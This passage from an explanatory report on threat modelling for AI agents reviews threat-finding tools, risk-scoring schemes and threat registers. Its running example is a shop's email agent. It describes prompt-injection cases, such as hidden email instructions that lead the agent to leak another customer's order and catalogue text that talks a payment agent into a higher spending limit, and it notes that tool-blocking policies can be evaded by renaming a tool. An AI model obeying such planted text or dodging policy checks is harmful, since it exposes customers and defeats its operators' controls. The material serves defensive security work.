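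| Law | Little or none | No | – | 45 |

The successful lists were 7 to 38 times as long as the experts'. Since the database held only 96 different threats, most entries must have been repeats. Sharif acknowledges that such lists create too much work for the user.

The tool produced these lists because it matched threats to six broad categories of asset, such as data, models and actors, rather than to individual assets. Sharif points out that anyone who placed one asset from each category anywhere in the diagram and filtered nothing out would see every threat in the database. The three unsuccessful participants had omitted a category or chosen unsuitable filters.

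The experiment therefore tested whether people selected enough options, and provides very little evidence that they could recognise a threat. Someone who printed the whole database without looking at the platform would have matched the experts perfectly. This makes the pharmacist's success less surprising than the 2024 paper describes it, especially since the pharmacist had at first put every available asset on the diagram. Sharif himself thinks the result may have been a coincidence.

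The study also had no comparison group. If some participants had used plain STRIDE, or just the list of 96 threats, the researchers could have estimated how much the tool contributed. The paper reports that none of the participants indicated any knowledge of cybersecurity, but the thesis describes one of the successful four as experienced in IT security.

The usability scores average 62. The paper calls this acceptable, while the thesis gives it a D. Sharif argues for a higher figure by discounting participants who gave inconsistent answers or seemed to make little effort. With seven participants, such choices easily change the average.

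Von der Assen and colleagues also tried the tool on a law firm's plan to draft objection letters with a language model. An architect drew the system, and the tool extracted ten assets from the drawing. The firm had chosen confidentiality as its main goal, which narrowed the assets to four, and the architect concentrated on customer information. Further filtering left three threats: sensitive data could leak through the prompt, appear in the output, or leave the firm's existing customer database. The tool suggested sensible controls, including anonymising the prompt and having a person review each letter.

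Prompt injection was not among the three. The architect had set aside the case files because they came from an outside service and so were not critical to the firm. But the model would read those files, and they could contain hidden instructions. In this case, manual review would limit the damage. The shop's agent sends its replies without review, so the same filtering could remove the most important threat from its list.

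### What does a language model miss when it drafts the threat model?

Some tools, such as ASTRIDE, have a language model write the threat model. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) measured how many threats one such tool finds, as part of a study of the Agent Payments Protocol. Google designed this protocol to let AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, with a digitally signed "mandate" as proof of what the user authorised.

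The researchers used MAESTRO to compile a catalogue of 48 threats to the protocol. They then gave a description of the system to STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model for STRIDE analysis. They ran it with gpt-5.3, once for each of five ways of deploying the protocol, and obtained 124 entries. A second model, gpt-5.5, compared these with the catalogue. A full match had to cover the affected component, the failure, its effect and any conditions on the deployment. A partial match had the main idea but missed at least one detail specific to the protocol.

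| What the attack corrupts | Full match | Partial match | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text and tool results an agent works from | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Proof of who authorised an action | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Trusted software, models and services | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The link between an authorisation and its transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence for later disputes | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **19** | **13** | **16** |

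STRIDE-GPT at least partly identified two thirds of the threats. It did best on authorisation, a familiar subject in ordinary security, and worst on evidence for disputes. The first row covers attacks similar to the shop's hidden email. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, a merchant uses catalogue text to persuade an agent that a 50-dollar camera needs an 80-dollar spending limit.

All 124 of the model's entries matched at least one threat in the catalogue, so none appeared to be made up. This is a weak test of accuracy, since an entry could broadly match a catalogued threat and still describe an attack that wouldn't work.

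The 16 misses are also less certain than they look. Two outside specialists confirmed the missed threats were genuine and distinct from the ones STRIDE-GPT found. But the researchers checked by hand only the matches the second model proposed, so nobody looked for matches it overlooked. A second run of STRIDE-GPT might also have found different threats.

These results don't show that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE, because the analysts differed as well as the frameworks. Researchers who had studied the protocol in depth used MAESTRO, while a language model working from a description used STRIDE. The researchers' own catalogue was also the reference list used for scoring. A fair comparison would give both frameworks to the same kind of analyst and have someone else write the reference list.

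Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that looks for these threats in a working implementation. It combines fixed checks of the code, a language model that looks for inconsistencies between the parties to a transaction, and simulated attacks. Across four versions of the researchers' own test system, the scanner detected 14 of 18 threats, while the fixed checks alone detected 10. The four it missed all belong in the first row of the table, so even with access to the code, the scanner was weakest at detecting attacks that mislead an agent.

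### What does a framework's coverage score measure?

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 published frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. OWASP's guidance on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. The frameworks were weakest overall on nondeterminism and data leakage.

These scores only measure whether a document addresses a threat. A team using the document could still miss that threat in its own system, just as the students overlooked entries in their own catalogue.

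A language model also generated the threats. The researchers wrote a technical description of agent systems that was thousands of pages long and prompted the model to look for threats in each part. It proposed about 1,700. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in AI agents did the first review, removing or revising threats that were redundant, wrong or out of scope.

The prompts required the model to explain why each threat differed from threats to a single AI system. A model will usually produce such an explanation even when there isn't a good one. For example, the list includes an attack that hijacks keyboard shortcuts so that a reviewer approves something by accident, which could happen on almost any approval screen. If many items are like this, the list partly measures how much ordinary security a framework covers.

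The percentage is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues state that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category, which could not be true if a framework covered 65.3% of all the threats. The 65.3% is probably an average score of about 1.96 out of 3, on a scale that starts at 1. If so, a framework that ignored every threat would still score 33%.

The ranking is a fair reason for the shop, which has one agent, to look at OWASP's list, as the team has already done. But the ranking doesn't show that the list will make the team's analysis more complete.

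### Which comparisons are missing?

None of these studies had comparable groups analyse the same AI system with different methods. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison between STRIDE and MAESTRO, between plain STRIDE and either version of STRIDE-AI, or between any of these and Intel's asset-centric method. The eSTRIDE study comes closest, but it was about vehicle systems. Claims that a new framework finds threats that STRIDE misses therefore rest on argument and examples chosen by the framework's supporters.

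Aviv and colleagues compared a language model's draft with a catalogue that people had compiled. A company deciding whether to use such a tool would also want to know how a team with a draft compares with a team without one. People with a draft might notice threats they would have missed, or they might assume that the job was already done. The second possibility is worth testing because the students were overconfident.

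All of these comparisons are limited by their reference lists of threats, which came from a catalogue or somebody's judgement. None of the studies checked whether the threats people found were the ones attackers later used. For an AI agent, researchers could avoid part of the problem by building a test system with known flaws. They could copy the shop's agent, leaving out the ownership check on order look-ups and letting anyone influence the customer notes by email. A separate group could then attack the copy and add any other weaknesses they found to the list of known flaws. Someone who didn't know which method each team had used would rate how serious the threats were.

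Such an experiment would need more teams than most of these studies had. In Scandariato and colleagues' results, recall had a standard deviation of 0.25. If recall varied as much among teams analysing an AI agent, researchers would need about 17 teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 in recall at the usual 5% significance level, and about 45 for a difference of 0.15.

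Until someone runs it, the shop has better evidence about how analyses fail than about which framework to choose. In the first student study, teams missed far more threats than they wrongly reported, and some teams missed nearly everything that others found. The shop could therefore have two people apply STRIDE to the diagram without seeing each other's lists, and ask a language model for a third list. Combining the lists would take an hour or two. If they had little in common, the team would know that each analyst had missed a lot and that there were probably more threats to find.

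## How should threats be ranked when failures are probabilistic?

A team that has listed its threats has to decide which to deal with first. Teams usually estimate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, then multiply the two. If a threat would cost 1,000 euros each time and the team expects it twice a year, it scores 2,000 euros a year. Teams without such figures often rate likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings instead.

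In its February 2026 post, Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't work for systems used at a massive scale, where a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. When the impact is severe but the likelihood is tiny, Microsoft says, this method creates "false comfort" and pressure to dismiss the threat.

### A one-in-a-million failure

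Suppose the shop receives 200 emails a day. The table compares it with busier systems that have the same failure rate.

| Interactions per day | Expected failures | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (the shop) | One every 14 years | 7% |
| 10,000 | Almost four a year | 97% |
| 1 million | One a day | Practically certain |
| 1 billion | 1,000 a day | Practically certain |

Microsoft's "thousands of times per day" therefore applies only to systems with billions of daily interactions. The arithmetic shows that a team must count failures per year rather than per interaction, not that multiplication is wrong. A yearly count already accounts for scale. Higher volume also multiplies the frequency of all accidental failures by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order.

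One better reason to distrust the product is that attackers decide how often to try. In the prompt injection competition described earlier, 0.5% of attacks on the most resistant model succeeded. If each email to the shop independently had that chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learned from the failures could do better.

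The product is also the same for a loss of 1,000 euros every year and a loss of a million euros once in a thousand years, though the shop could absorb the first and might not survive the second. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of such a rare event with any confidence, particularly for a system a few months old.

### Ranking by impact

Microsoft instead ranks threats by impact and uses likelihood to decide what form the response should take. A severe threat gets attention however rare it is, but the response to a rare one may rely on manual escalation and review. Frequent failures need automated controls because people couldn't keep up with them. Every threat needs a response plan, even an unlikely one.

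On a scale of low, medium and high, many threats will tie for first place. The shop's team could reasonably give the top rating to leaked orders, false customer notes and unsafe advice about damaged lamps. Microsoft offers no finer scale and no rule for breaking ties.

The proposal partly answers this, because ranking matters less when every severe threat gets a plan than when the team ignores threats below a cutoff. A manual process is also fairly quick to set up, which leaves engineers free to work on the frequent failures. But they still have to build the automated controls in some order, and manual escalation depends on somebody noticing the failure. An outsider who receives another customer's order has no reason to report it, and any report would come after the disclosure.

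A sensible compromise is to rank threats by impact first and use likelihood to break ties, so that a severe threat never ranks below a minor one because it is less likely. The team would still need a more precise way to judge impact.

### How much can the agent do before someone else decides?

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, offers three measures that help rank threats without an estimate of likelihood.

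- **Reachable surface** is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. For the shop's agent, this includes every order record, the customer notes, refunds, anyone who emails and the model provider.
- **Effective blast radius** is the harm that remains possible once the controls are in force. In the current design, one hidden instruction could expose any customer's order. With the ownership check, an outsider could obtain only orders belonging to an address they can forge.
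- **Maximum completed effect** is the worst result an agent can bring about on its own, before a person or a separate control has to decide whether it may continue.

Staff must approve any refund over 100 euros, but this limit applies to each refund separately, so the shop could lose more than that in total. If an attacker obtained 50 refunds of 100 euros overnight, the shop would lose 5,000 euros without any staff approval. A daily cap on total refunds would fix this, and the team can see the need for one without knowing how often injections succeed.

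OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but it doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another route. The shop's agent sends replies without approval, so for stolen order details the completed effect is disclosure, which nobody can reverse.

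OpenAI presents the measures as a quick assessment to use alongside threat modelling and attaches no numbers to them. Reachable surface describes the whole agent, so it is better for comparing designs than for ranking threats to a single design. Maximum completed effect is the most useful for ranking because the team can work it out for each threat. It can also distinguish two threats rated "high" impact, since one may stop at a cap while the other continues until somebody notices.

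### CVSS scores for threats to language models

Many security teams use CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst records how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether it depends on a user's action. The analyst also records the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a formula calculates the score from these entries.

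In *LLM in the Middle* (2025), Moia, Sanz and colleagues rated 52 threats to language-model systems with CVSS version 3.1 and again with the OWASP Risk Rating, which scores likelihood and impact from 0 to 9. The two methods gave 29 threats the same severity label. OWASP's label was higher for 17 and lower for six. OWASP rated six threats critical, while CVSS rated none that high.

Some of the disagreement comes from the cut-offs in OWASP's method. It converts likelihood and impact to low, medium or high before combining them, and "high" starts at 6. A threat that scored 5.8 for both was rated medium. Another, with a likelihood of 6.5 and an impact of 3.8, was rated high, although the product of its scores is lower (about 24 compared with 33).

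CVSS also produced many ties, with nine threats scoring exactly 7.6. Moia and colleagues explain that most of the ties involve jailbreaks, because different ways of jailbreaking a model are similar in difficulty and effect. CVSS scores may therefore not separate threats that tie under Microsoft's scheme.

The scores depend on several judgements that the final number doesn't show. Moia and colleagues imagined one attack scenario for each threat and assumed that the target had the necessary weakness. They left out business impact because it varies between companies, and they acknowledge that the ratings reflect their own interpretations. The choice of scenario can change a score a lot. When they later considered particular deployments, impersonating a user scored 6.4 for a model on a remote server but 5.0 for one on the user's own device, which an attacker would have to reach physically.

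CVSS is also a poor fit for probabilistic failures. Attack complexity can only be low or high, so an injection that works once in ten attempts may get the same rating as one that works once in 10,000.

### Does AIVSS solve this?

OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) described it as a draft, with version 1.0 expected in 2026. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. As of early October, version 1.0 doesn't appear to have been released.

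AIVSS starts with a score from CVSS version 4.0 and raises it according to what the agent can do. The analyst gives ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. These are autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of context, nondeterminism, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and self-modification. The calculation is:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
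- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial controls and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which brings the final score to 7.1. OWASP concludes that in such cases the team should restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This is useful advice that a team wouldn't get from the CVSS score alone.

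AIVSS is less useful for ranking threats. CVSS spreads OWASP's ten examples over all four severity bands, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so seven of the ten tie for first place. High scores are expected because the examples are serious risks with no mitigations, but even the exact scores put the threats in almost the same order as CVSS does. Apart from ties, only cascading failures and identity impersonation change places.

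Small differences in judgement can also move a threat to another band. Suppose two analysts score the same flaw in the shop's agent, both starting from a CVSS score of 5.0. The first gives autonomy and nondeterminism 0.5 each, because large refunds need approval and the agent has some safeguards, and her factors add up to 4.5. The second gives both factors 1, and his add up to 5.5. If she counts the shop's email filter as a partial mitigation and he considers it too weak to count, her score is 6.0 (medium) and his is 7.7 (high), though both ratings are defensible.

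The nondeterminism factor describes how much an agent's behaviour varies, not how often an attack succeeds. It also has little effect. With a CVSS score of 5.0, raising the factor from 0 to 1 adds less than half a point.

The lowest mitigation factor is also questionable. OWASP chose 0.67 because it believes no control can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour, and it calls the value provisional until companies report how well their mitigations work. That limit is reasonable for a filter that a reworded email might get past. But the ownership check doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, and the formula still lets it reduce the score by no more than a third.

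OWASP warns users not to average the scores, because the gap between 5 and 6 doesn't represent the same difference in harm as the gap between 9 and 10. OWASP's own formula has the same problem, since it adds and multiplies such ratings. OWASP is also working on a decision tree, in which an analyst answers questions to arrive at an action. This may suit a small team better than a score given to one decimal place.

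### The law firm's simulation

ThreatFinderAI, the tool that suggests threats from a drawing of a system, can also express risk as a range of financial losses. Von der Assen and colleagues used this feature for the law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. Two risks remained after the planned controls. Anonymisation could fail, leading to a fine or lost customers. The case files come from a commercial service, so the firm could also overlook copyrighted text in a letter and end up in a legal dispute.

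The firm's estimates cover ten years, and all amounts are in Swiss francs. The confidence level is how sure the estimator is that the true value falls within the range.

| Scenario | Events in ten years | Loss per event | Confidence | Optimistic result | Expected result | Pessimistic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 90% | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
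| Customer losses | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 90% | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 95% | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

The tool models the size of each loss with a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few losses far larger than the rest. It models the number of events with a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of zero, one, two or more events from their average number. It then runs 100,000 trials, drawing from both distributions in each. The optimistic, expected and pessimistic results are the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the trial totals, so "expected" means the median, not the average.

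The results are too high for these inputs. For customer losses, the midpoints are 2.5 events and 300,000 francs, which multiply to 750,000. The reported median is 2.4 times that. The few very large losses can't explain the gap, because they raise the average of a log-normal distribution above its median, and the reported figure is a median. If 90% of losses fall between 100,000 and 500,000 francs, the average loss is about 252,000, and 2.5 of them total 630,000.

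The legal dispute provides a clearer check. With an average of 0.5 disputes in ten years, the chance of having none is e^−0.5, or 61%. More than half of the trials should therefore show no loss, so the median should be zero, but the reported median is 292,027 francs.

The tool may have taken the highest number of events as the average. With an average of one dispute, 37% of trials would have none, 37% would have one and 18% would have two. The median trial would then have one dispute and the pessimistic trial two, which fits the reported figures, where the pessimistic result is almost exactly double the median. But five customer losses averaging 252,000 francs make 1.26 million, well short of 1.8 million, so the tool must also have used larger losses than the ranges suggest.

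The period the results cover is also unclear. Von der Assen and colleagues call them annualised, although the inputs cover ten years. If the results are annual, the midpoint estimate for customer losses falls to 75,000 francs and the reported median is 24 times too high. The paper doesn't mention either discrepancy or give the formulas that turn the estimates into distributions, but the tool's code is public, so someone could check how it calculates them.

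Recalculating from the stated ranges leaves the three risks in the same order as in the paper, with average losses over ten years of about 630,000 francs for lost customers, 123,000 for a dispute and 40,000 for fines. But a firm deciding whether automated letters would save more than they put at risk would need the amounts to be right. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the underlying estimates, because there is so little data on AI risks. Still, a simulation's assumptions are expressed in francs and events, so an outsider can find an error like this one.

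### Two rankings for the shop

The shop's team can compare the product with Microsoft's approach on three of its threats. The figures below are invented and assume the team has capped total daily refunds.

| Threat | Times per year | Cost each time (euros) | Cost per year (euros) | Rank by product | Rank by impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets a refund that staff have refused | 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 1 | 3 |
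| An outsider obtains another customer's order | 2 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone is injured after the agent calls a damaged lamp safe | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 1 |

Refunds rank first by the product of likelihood and impact, but the lamp ranks first by impact alone. The lamp's position under the product depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.01, the number the team knows least about. If such an injury happened once in 15 years instead of once in 100, the lamp would cost about 6,700 euros a year and lead both rankings. The team also has to put a price on an injury, and the table makes the injury look as routine as a refund.

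The shop should therefore deal with the lamp first. Considering likelihood, as Microsoft does, then supports the controls the team already has in mind. Emails about damaged electrical goods are rare enough for support staff to handle, but disputed refunds come up about twice a week, which is often enough to justify the automatic check for an earlier refusal.

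## What must a threat register contain to be usable?

The shop's team has found and ranked its threats, and somebody must now build the controls needed to make customers safer. A threat register is the table the team uses to manage that work. Each row holds one threat, the team's response, the people responsible, an acceptance criterion (a testable condition the mitigation must meet before launch) and the current status.

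### What the team should have before launch

The register is one of seven documents that the shop needs, and each supports a different decision.

| Deliverable | Decision it supports | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of the system as built | Whether the analysis covers the product that is about to ship | The first diagram had no logs, so the final one must add them |
| Asset list | What the agent must never do | Give advice on damaged electrical goods |
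| Assumptions about consumed assets | Whether to rely on a supplier, and what to check first | The model provider deletes prompts within 30 days (an invented figure) |
| Threat register | What to build before launch, and who builds it | The ownership check on the order look-up |
| Threats ruled out, with reasons | Which threats to leave alone, and what would reopen them | Attacks between agents, because the shop has only one |
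| Test plan | Whether each mitigation works well enough | Requests for other people's orders, sent straight to the look-up |
| Statement of residual risk | Whether to launch | Someone who breaks into a customer's mailbox can still ask about that customer's orders |

Teams often leave assumptions vague. MAESTRO's *Templates*, from the framework's playbook, includes a card for recording each assumption, the reason for it, the consequences if it is wrong, how to check it and whether anyone has done so. The assumption must be specific enough to be proved false, and "the system is mostly secure" is too vague for that. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that develops web standards, suggests asking which threat would appear if the assumption failed. For example, if the shop's provider kept prompts indefinitely, a break-in there could expose years of customers' emails and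 orders. MAESTRO recommends treating an unchecked assumption as a risk in its own right if the consequences of being wrong are serious. The assumption that the provider does not keep prompts indefinitely therefore belongs in the register until someone has checked the contract.

The list of threats ruled out needs similar care. W3C distinguishes accepting a threat, which is a response, from placing it out of scope, which is a decision about what to analyse. The shop accepts a threat when it could happen but the shop has decided to tolerate it. Attacks between agents are out of scope because the shop's agent doesn't deal with other agents. If the team writes that reason down, it will know to reconsider those attacks if this changes.

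NIST's current guidance on risk registers, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), tells organisations that are new to risk management not to wait for a finished register before they deal with obvious problems.

### The fields in a row

A hurried team might write this row:

| Threat | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | High | Add guardrails |

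An engineer could add a filter for suspicious emails and close the row, even though the look-up would still return any customer's order. The row needs 14 fields to prevent this and similar failures.

The **identifier** lets tests, code changes and other documents refer to the same threat. It should be unique to the project. MAESTRO's *Worked Example*, a threat model for three imaginary agents that review and deploy software, uses T1 for prompt injection, but T1 in OWASP's list of threats means memory poisoning, so the example needs a cross-reference table. MAESTRO suggests a project prefix, as in PROJ-T1.

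The **asset** field identifies what the team needs to protect. Without it, an engineer who reads "prompt injection" might hide the agent's system prompt, when the shop's main concern is its customers' orders.

The **threat** should be a sentence that runs from cause to harm. Quinn and colleagues ask for the source of the threat, the event, the weakness it exploits, the assets affected and the harmful result. In their example, construction work cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable, which interrupts communications with a data centre and makes financial systems unavailable. A reader can see that burying the cable in a conduit would help. "Prompt injection" is only the name of a technique, so a reader can't tell whether the shop needs an ownership check or a cap on refunds.

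**Preconditions** are what an attacker must have before starting. Recording them keeps a team from overrating an attack that requires unusual access, and may help the team find a control that would deny the attacker one of these preconditions.

**Severity** is ambiguous unless the row also lists **existing controls**. Quinn and colleagues distinguish inherent risk, the risk if nobody has done anything about a threat, from current risk, the risk given what the organisation already does. They mostly use current risk because nearly every organisation has taken some precautions. The list of controls shows which kind of risk a rating describes, and which ratings to review if someone later switches off a control such as the email filter.

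The **response** records whether the team will reduce, eliminate, transfer or accept the threat, and exactly how. W3C advises people who write web standards to link each threat to the requirement that addresses it, instead of only calling the threat "mitigated". A product team can similarly link each threat to the code or setting that addresses it.

The **risk owner** is the named person accountable for the threat and for the decision to reduce or accept it. An **action owner** has to build or operate a particular mitigation. Each row needs both, because without an action owner everyone may assume that someone else is building the mitigation, and without a risk owner an engineer may end up deciding how much risk the company takes.

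The **acceptance criterion** prevents an argument on launch day about whether the guardrails are finished. Quinn and colleagues distinguish a general aim from a measurable limit when discussing how much risk an organisation will tolerate. A company's general aim might be for email to work for "the large majority" of the day. An engineer can test only a measurable limit, such as a ban on interruptions of more than five minutes during core hours.

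**Evidence** is the result of that test, with the date and the software version. It keeps a team from assuming that a control works because its code has been written. MAESTRO's card for checking mitigations calls for the file, function and line numbers, which show that the control exists but not that it stops the attack.

**Residual risk** records what could still happen, so that nobody reads "reduced" as "impossible".

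**Status** separates planned controls from working ones. MAESTRO's worked example lists 32 mitigations, but only five are in place and another seven are partly in place. Without the status column, the system would look well protected. The example also lists the automatic replacement of leaked passwords and keys twice, once as "not implemented" and once, combined with removing them from logs, as "partially implemented". A reader can't tell whether anyone has started on the replacement.

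Finally, a **review trigger** is the event or date that makes the team look at the row again. Without one, a row can stay closed even after the product changes.

### A complete row for the hidden email

The shop's team can now rewrite "prompt injection, high, add guardrails". The names, dates, build number and test results below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SHOP-04 |
| Asset | Other customers' names, addresses and purchases in the order records |
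| Threat | Because the look-up returns any order the model asks for, an outsider who hides instructions in an email can receive another customer's order in the reply, which discloses that customer's name, address and purchases |
| Preconditions | The outsider has an email account and knows or guesses an order number |
| Severity | High impact, since nobody can reverse a disclosure; expected about twice a year |
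| Existing controls | An email filter that catches some hidden instructions |
| Response | Reduce. (a) Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the customer whose email the agent is answering. (b) The program sends order details only to the address on the order |
| Risk owner | Ana Ruiz, head of customer service |
| Action owner | Jonas Weber, engineer, for (a); Lena Fischer, engineer, for (b) |
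| Acceptance criterion | (a) The look-up refuses all 500 test requests for someone else's order and answers all 100 requests for the customer's own. (b) In 100 test emails that give a different reply address, order details go only to the address on the order |
| Evidence | (a) 500 refused and 100 answered on 5 October 2026, build 212. (b) No test yet |
| Residual risk | Someone who has broken into a customer's mailbox can still obtain that customer's orders |
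| Status | (a) Passed. (b) In progress, due 16 October 2026 |
| Review trigger | A new tool, a change in how the shop identifies senders, or a report of a misdirected order; otherwise 1 April 2027 |

The first criterion includes 100 legitimate requests because a look-up that refused everything would pass the other 500. The tests also call the look-up directly, so the result doesn't depend on how the model reacts to a particular email.

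The row deliberately covers only one consequence of prompt injection. The refused refund needs a separate row, because the ownership check doesn't stop it.

### What published templates leave out

The table compares the 14 fields with MAESTRO's cards and the register in NIST's guidance. Quinn and colleagues supplement that register with a "risk detail record", which holds information that would make the register too long.

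| Field | MAESTRO | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Yes | Yes |
| Asset | Affected components only | Within the description |
| Threat from cause to harm | Split between description and impact | Yes |
| Preconditions | Yes | Within the description |
| Severity | Yes | Yes |
| Existing controls | From the status of each mitigation | No separate field |
| Response | Yes | Yes, with its cost |
| Risk owner | On the residual-risk card | Yes |
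| Action owner | A team or a person | In the detail record |
| Acceptance criterion | No | No |
| Evidence | Location in the code, and whether tests exist | No separate field |
| Residual risk | Yes | Optional |
| Status | Yes | Yes |
| Review trigger | Dates and events | Date of next assessment, in the detail record |

Neither template has an acceptance criterion. MAESTRO comes closest with a field for test coverage, but its possible values are "covered", "partial" and "none". A team could mark a mitigation "covered" because a test exists, without deciding what result would be good enough. Quinn and colleagues mention that an organisation might record its target for residual risk, but a target of "low" is still hard to test.

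MAESTRO requires more information than NIST but spreads it across several cards. A single threat with one mitigation needs a threat card, a mitigation card, a code-validation card and a residual-risk card, which have 43 fields between them, including repeated identifiers. The team produces what MAESTRO calls a "complete threat register" while identifying threats. This register covers severity, likelihood and the type of attack, but has no response, owner or status, so a team that stopped there would have no record of who was going to address each threat.

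According to MAESTRO's residual-risk card, every accepted or deferred risk "MUST have a named risk owner", but the table of residual risks in the worked example has no column for an owner. The table rates the remaining risk of prompt injection as high and marks it "Accepted with monitoring". Another high risk is that overworked reviewers will approve deployments without proper checks. The example proposes three controls for this, none of which exists yet, and gives the decision as "Accepted — highest priority". It isn't clear whether the team has agreed to tolerate the risk or plans to fix it first. These flaws matter even though the system is imaginary, because readers will copy the example.

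NIST's register is much shorter, with 12 fields, and puts the risk owner in the main table. It suits managers who compare risks across a company. An engineer would also need the detail record, which contains the action owners and completion dates. Quinn and colleagues allow organisations to add or remove fields, so the shop could add an acceptance criterion and a link to the evidence.

Machine-readable formats may make such registers easier to share. NIST (2020) supplied data formats for the register and detail record with the previous edition of its guidance, and IriusRisk has an open format for describing a system's components and trust zones. OWASP is extending CycloneDX, its standard for listing the parts of a piece of software, to represent threat models and risk registers directly. When the extension was first proposed, a CycloneDX file could only attach or link to a threat model in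 another format. Version 2.0, which the project expects to release in autumn 2026, will include the extension, with separate ratings for inherent, residual and target risk. It will also record the evidence for each finding, its date and who made it.

That would fill the gap for evidence in NIST's register. The announcement also promises owners, target dates and statuses for a company's encryption, but it doesn't mention acceptance criteria for threats. If a register were in such a format, a program could flag every row that has no owner or is overdue. A vague entry like "add guardrails" would be harder to flag, because the field isn't empty.

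### Microsoft's threat model for an agent toolkit

Few companies publish the threat models of their AI products. Microsoft has done so for its Agent Governance Toolkit, software that checks agents' actions against a company's policies before the actions run. The *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* describes four trust boundaries and gives one example risk for each STRIDE category. It also lists 15 threats by software package and maps six broad threats to the packages that help against them.

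This is a useful overview of the toolkit, but it falls well short of a register. It lists threats, mitigations and residual risks, but has no threat identifiers, severity ratings, owners, acceptance criteria, statuses or review triggers. For example, it lists "Sandboxed execution" as a control for data theft without linking to the code that implements it or to a test showing that it works.

The most usable rows concern configuration. Microsoft warns that the toolkit allows every action if nobody loads a policy. An agent can also get round a rule that blocks a tool by name if someone registers the tool under a different name. For both problems, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that blocks anything a policy doesn't allow, and it names two commands that check whether enforcement is active. These rows include a cause, a consequence, a response and a way to check it. Microsoft credits them to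 an outside security test by the company Periculo, which may explain why they are so specific.

They also affect how a customer should read the other tables. Those tables list "policy rules" as a control against agents that exceed their permissions, but the rules protect nobody until the customer writes them. The tables therefore describe what the toolkit can do, and a particular company may have much less protection. Microsoft includes this gap in its list of nine residual risks.

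That list mixes several kinds of problem. The risk that approvers make unsafe decisions under time pressure is residual, since it remains after the approval step is in place. The toolkit doesn't govern physical machinery, which W3C would record as a decision about scope. Another entry is a defect. Agents built with the Python and .NET versions have identifiers that start differently from those built with the other versions, so a rule written for one format can miss agents that use the other. Someone could fix that, so in a register it would have an action owner and a due date.

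Microsoft has added a section on websites and software packages that impersonate the project, but the STRIDE table and the nine residual risks are unchanged from an earlier version. The document has no version number or change log, so a reader can't tell what prompted the addition or whether anyone reviewed the rest at the same time.

Some of these omissions are reasonable. Microsoft calls the document a summary and may keep owners and test results in an internal register. It also can't name a risk owner at every company that uses the toolkit. If the shop adopted the toolkit, it would be a consumed asset, and the published threat model would be a good source of assumptions to check. One such assumption is that strict mode is on in the live system. To test this, an engineer could give the agent a harmless tool that no policy mentions and check whether the toolkit blocks it.

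### Will anyone read it?

A register of 50 threats with 14 fields each has 700 cells. W3C warns that readers struggle to absorb huge tables of threats and advises against large spreadsheets. It recommends choosing the most relevant threats and listing them by priority, so that someone who reads only the beginning still learns what matters most.

W3C's advice is the judgement of the guide's editors, who write for people implementing web standards and cite no measurements of what readers do. The nearest evidence is the student study of STRIDE, in which the length of the catalogue seemed to overwhelm the teams. This problem is likely to get worse as tools generate more of the entries. TITO's 204 recommended mitigations for one agent would be a lot for a small company to read, let alone carry out.

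The first remedy is to merge rows that share a mitigation. The shop's team had listed a threat in which a stranger poses as another customer by imitating a note from support staff. The look-up's ownership check uses the sender's address and ignores claims in the text, so the team can merge this threat with the hidden email in SHOP-04. The refused refund stays separate, because merging by cause would bring back the row that read only "prompt injection".

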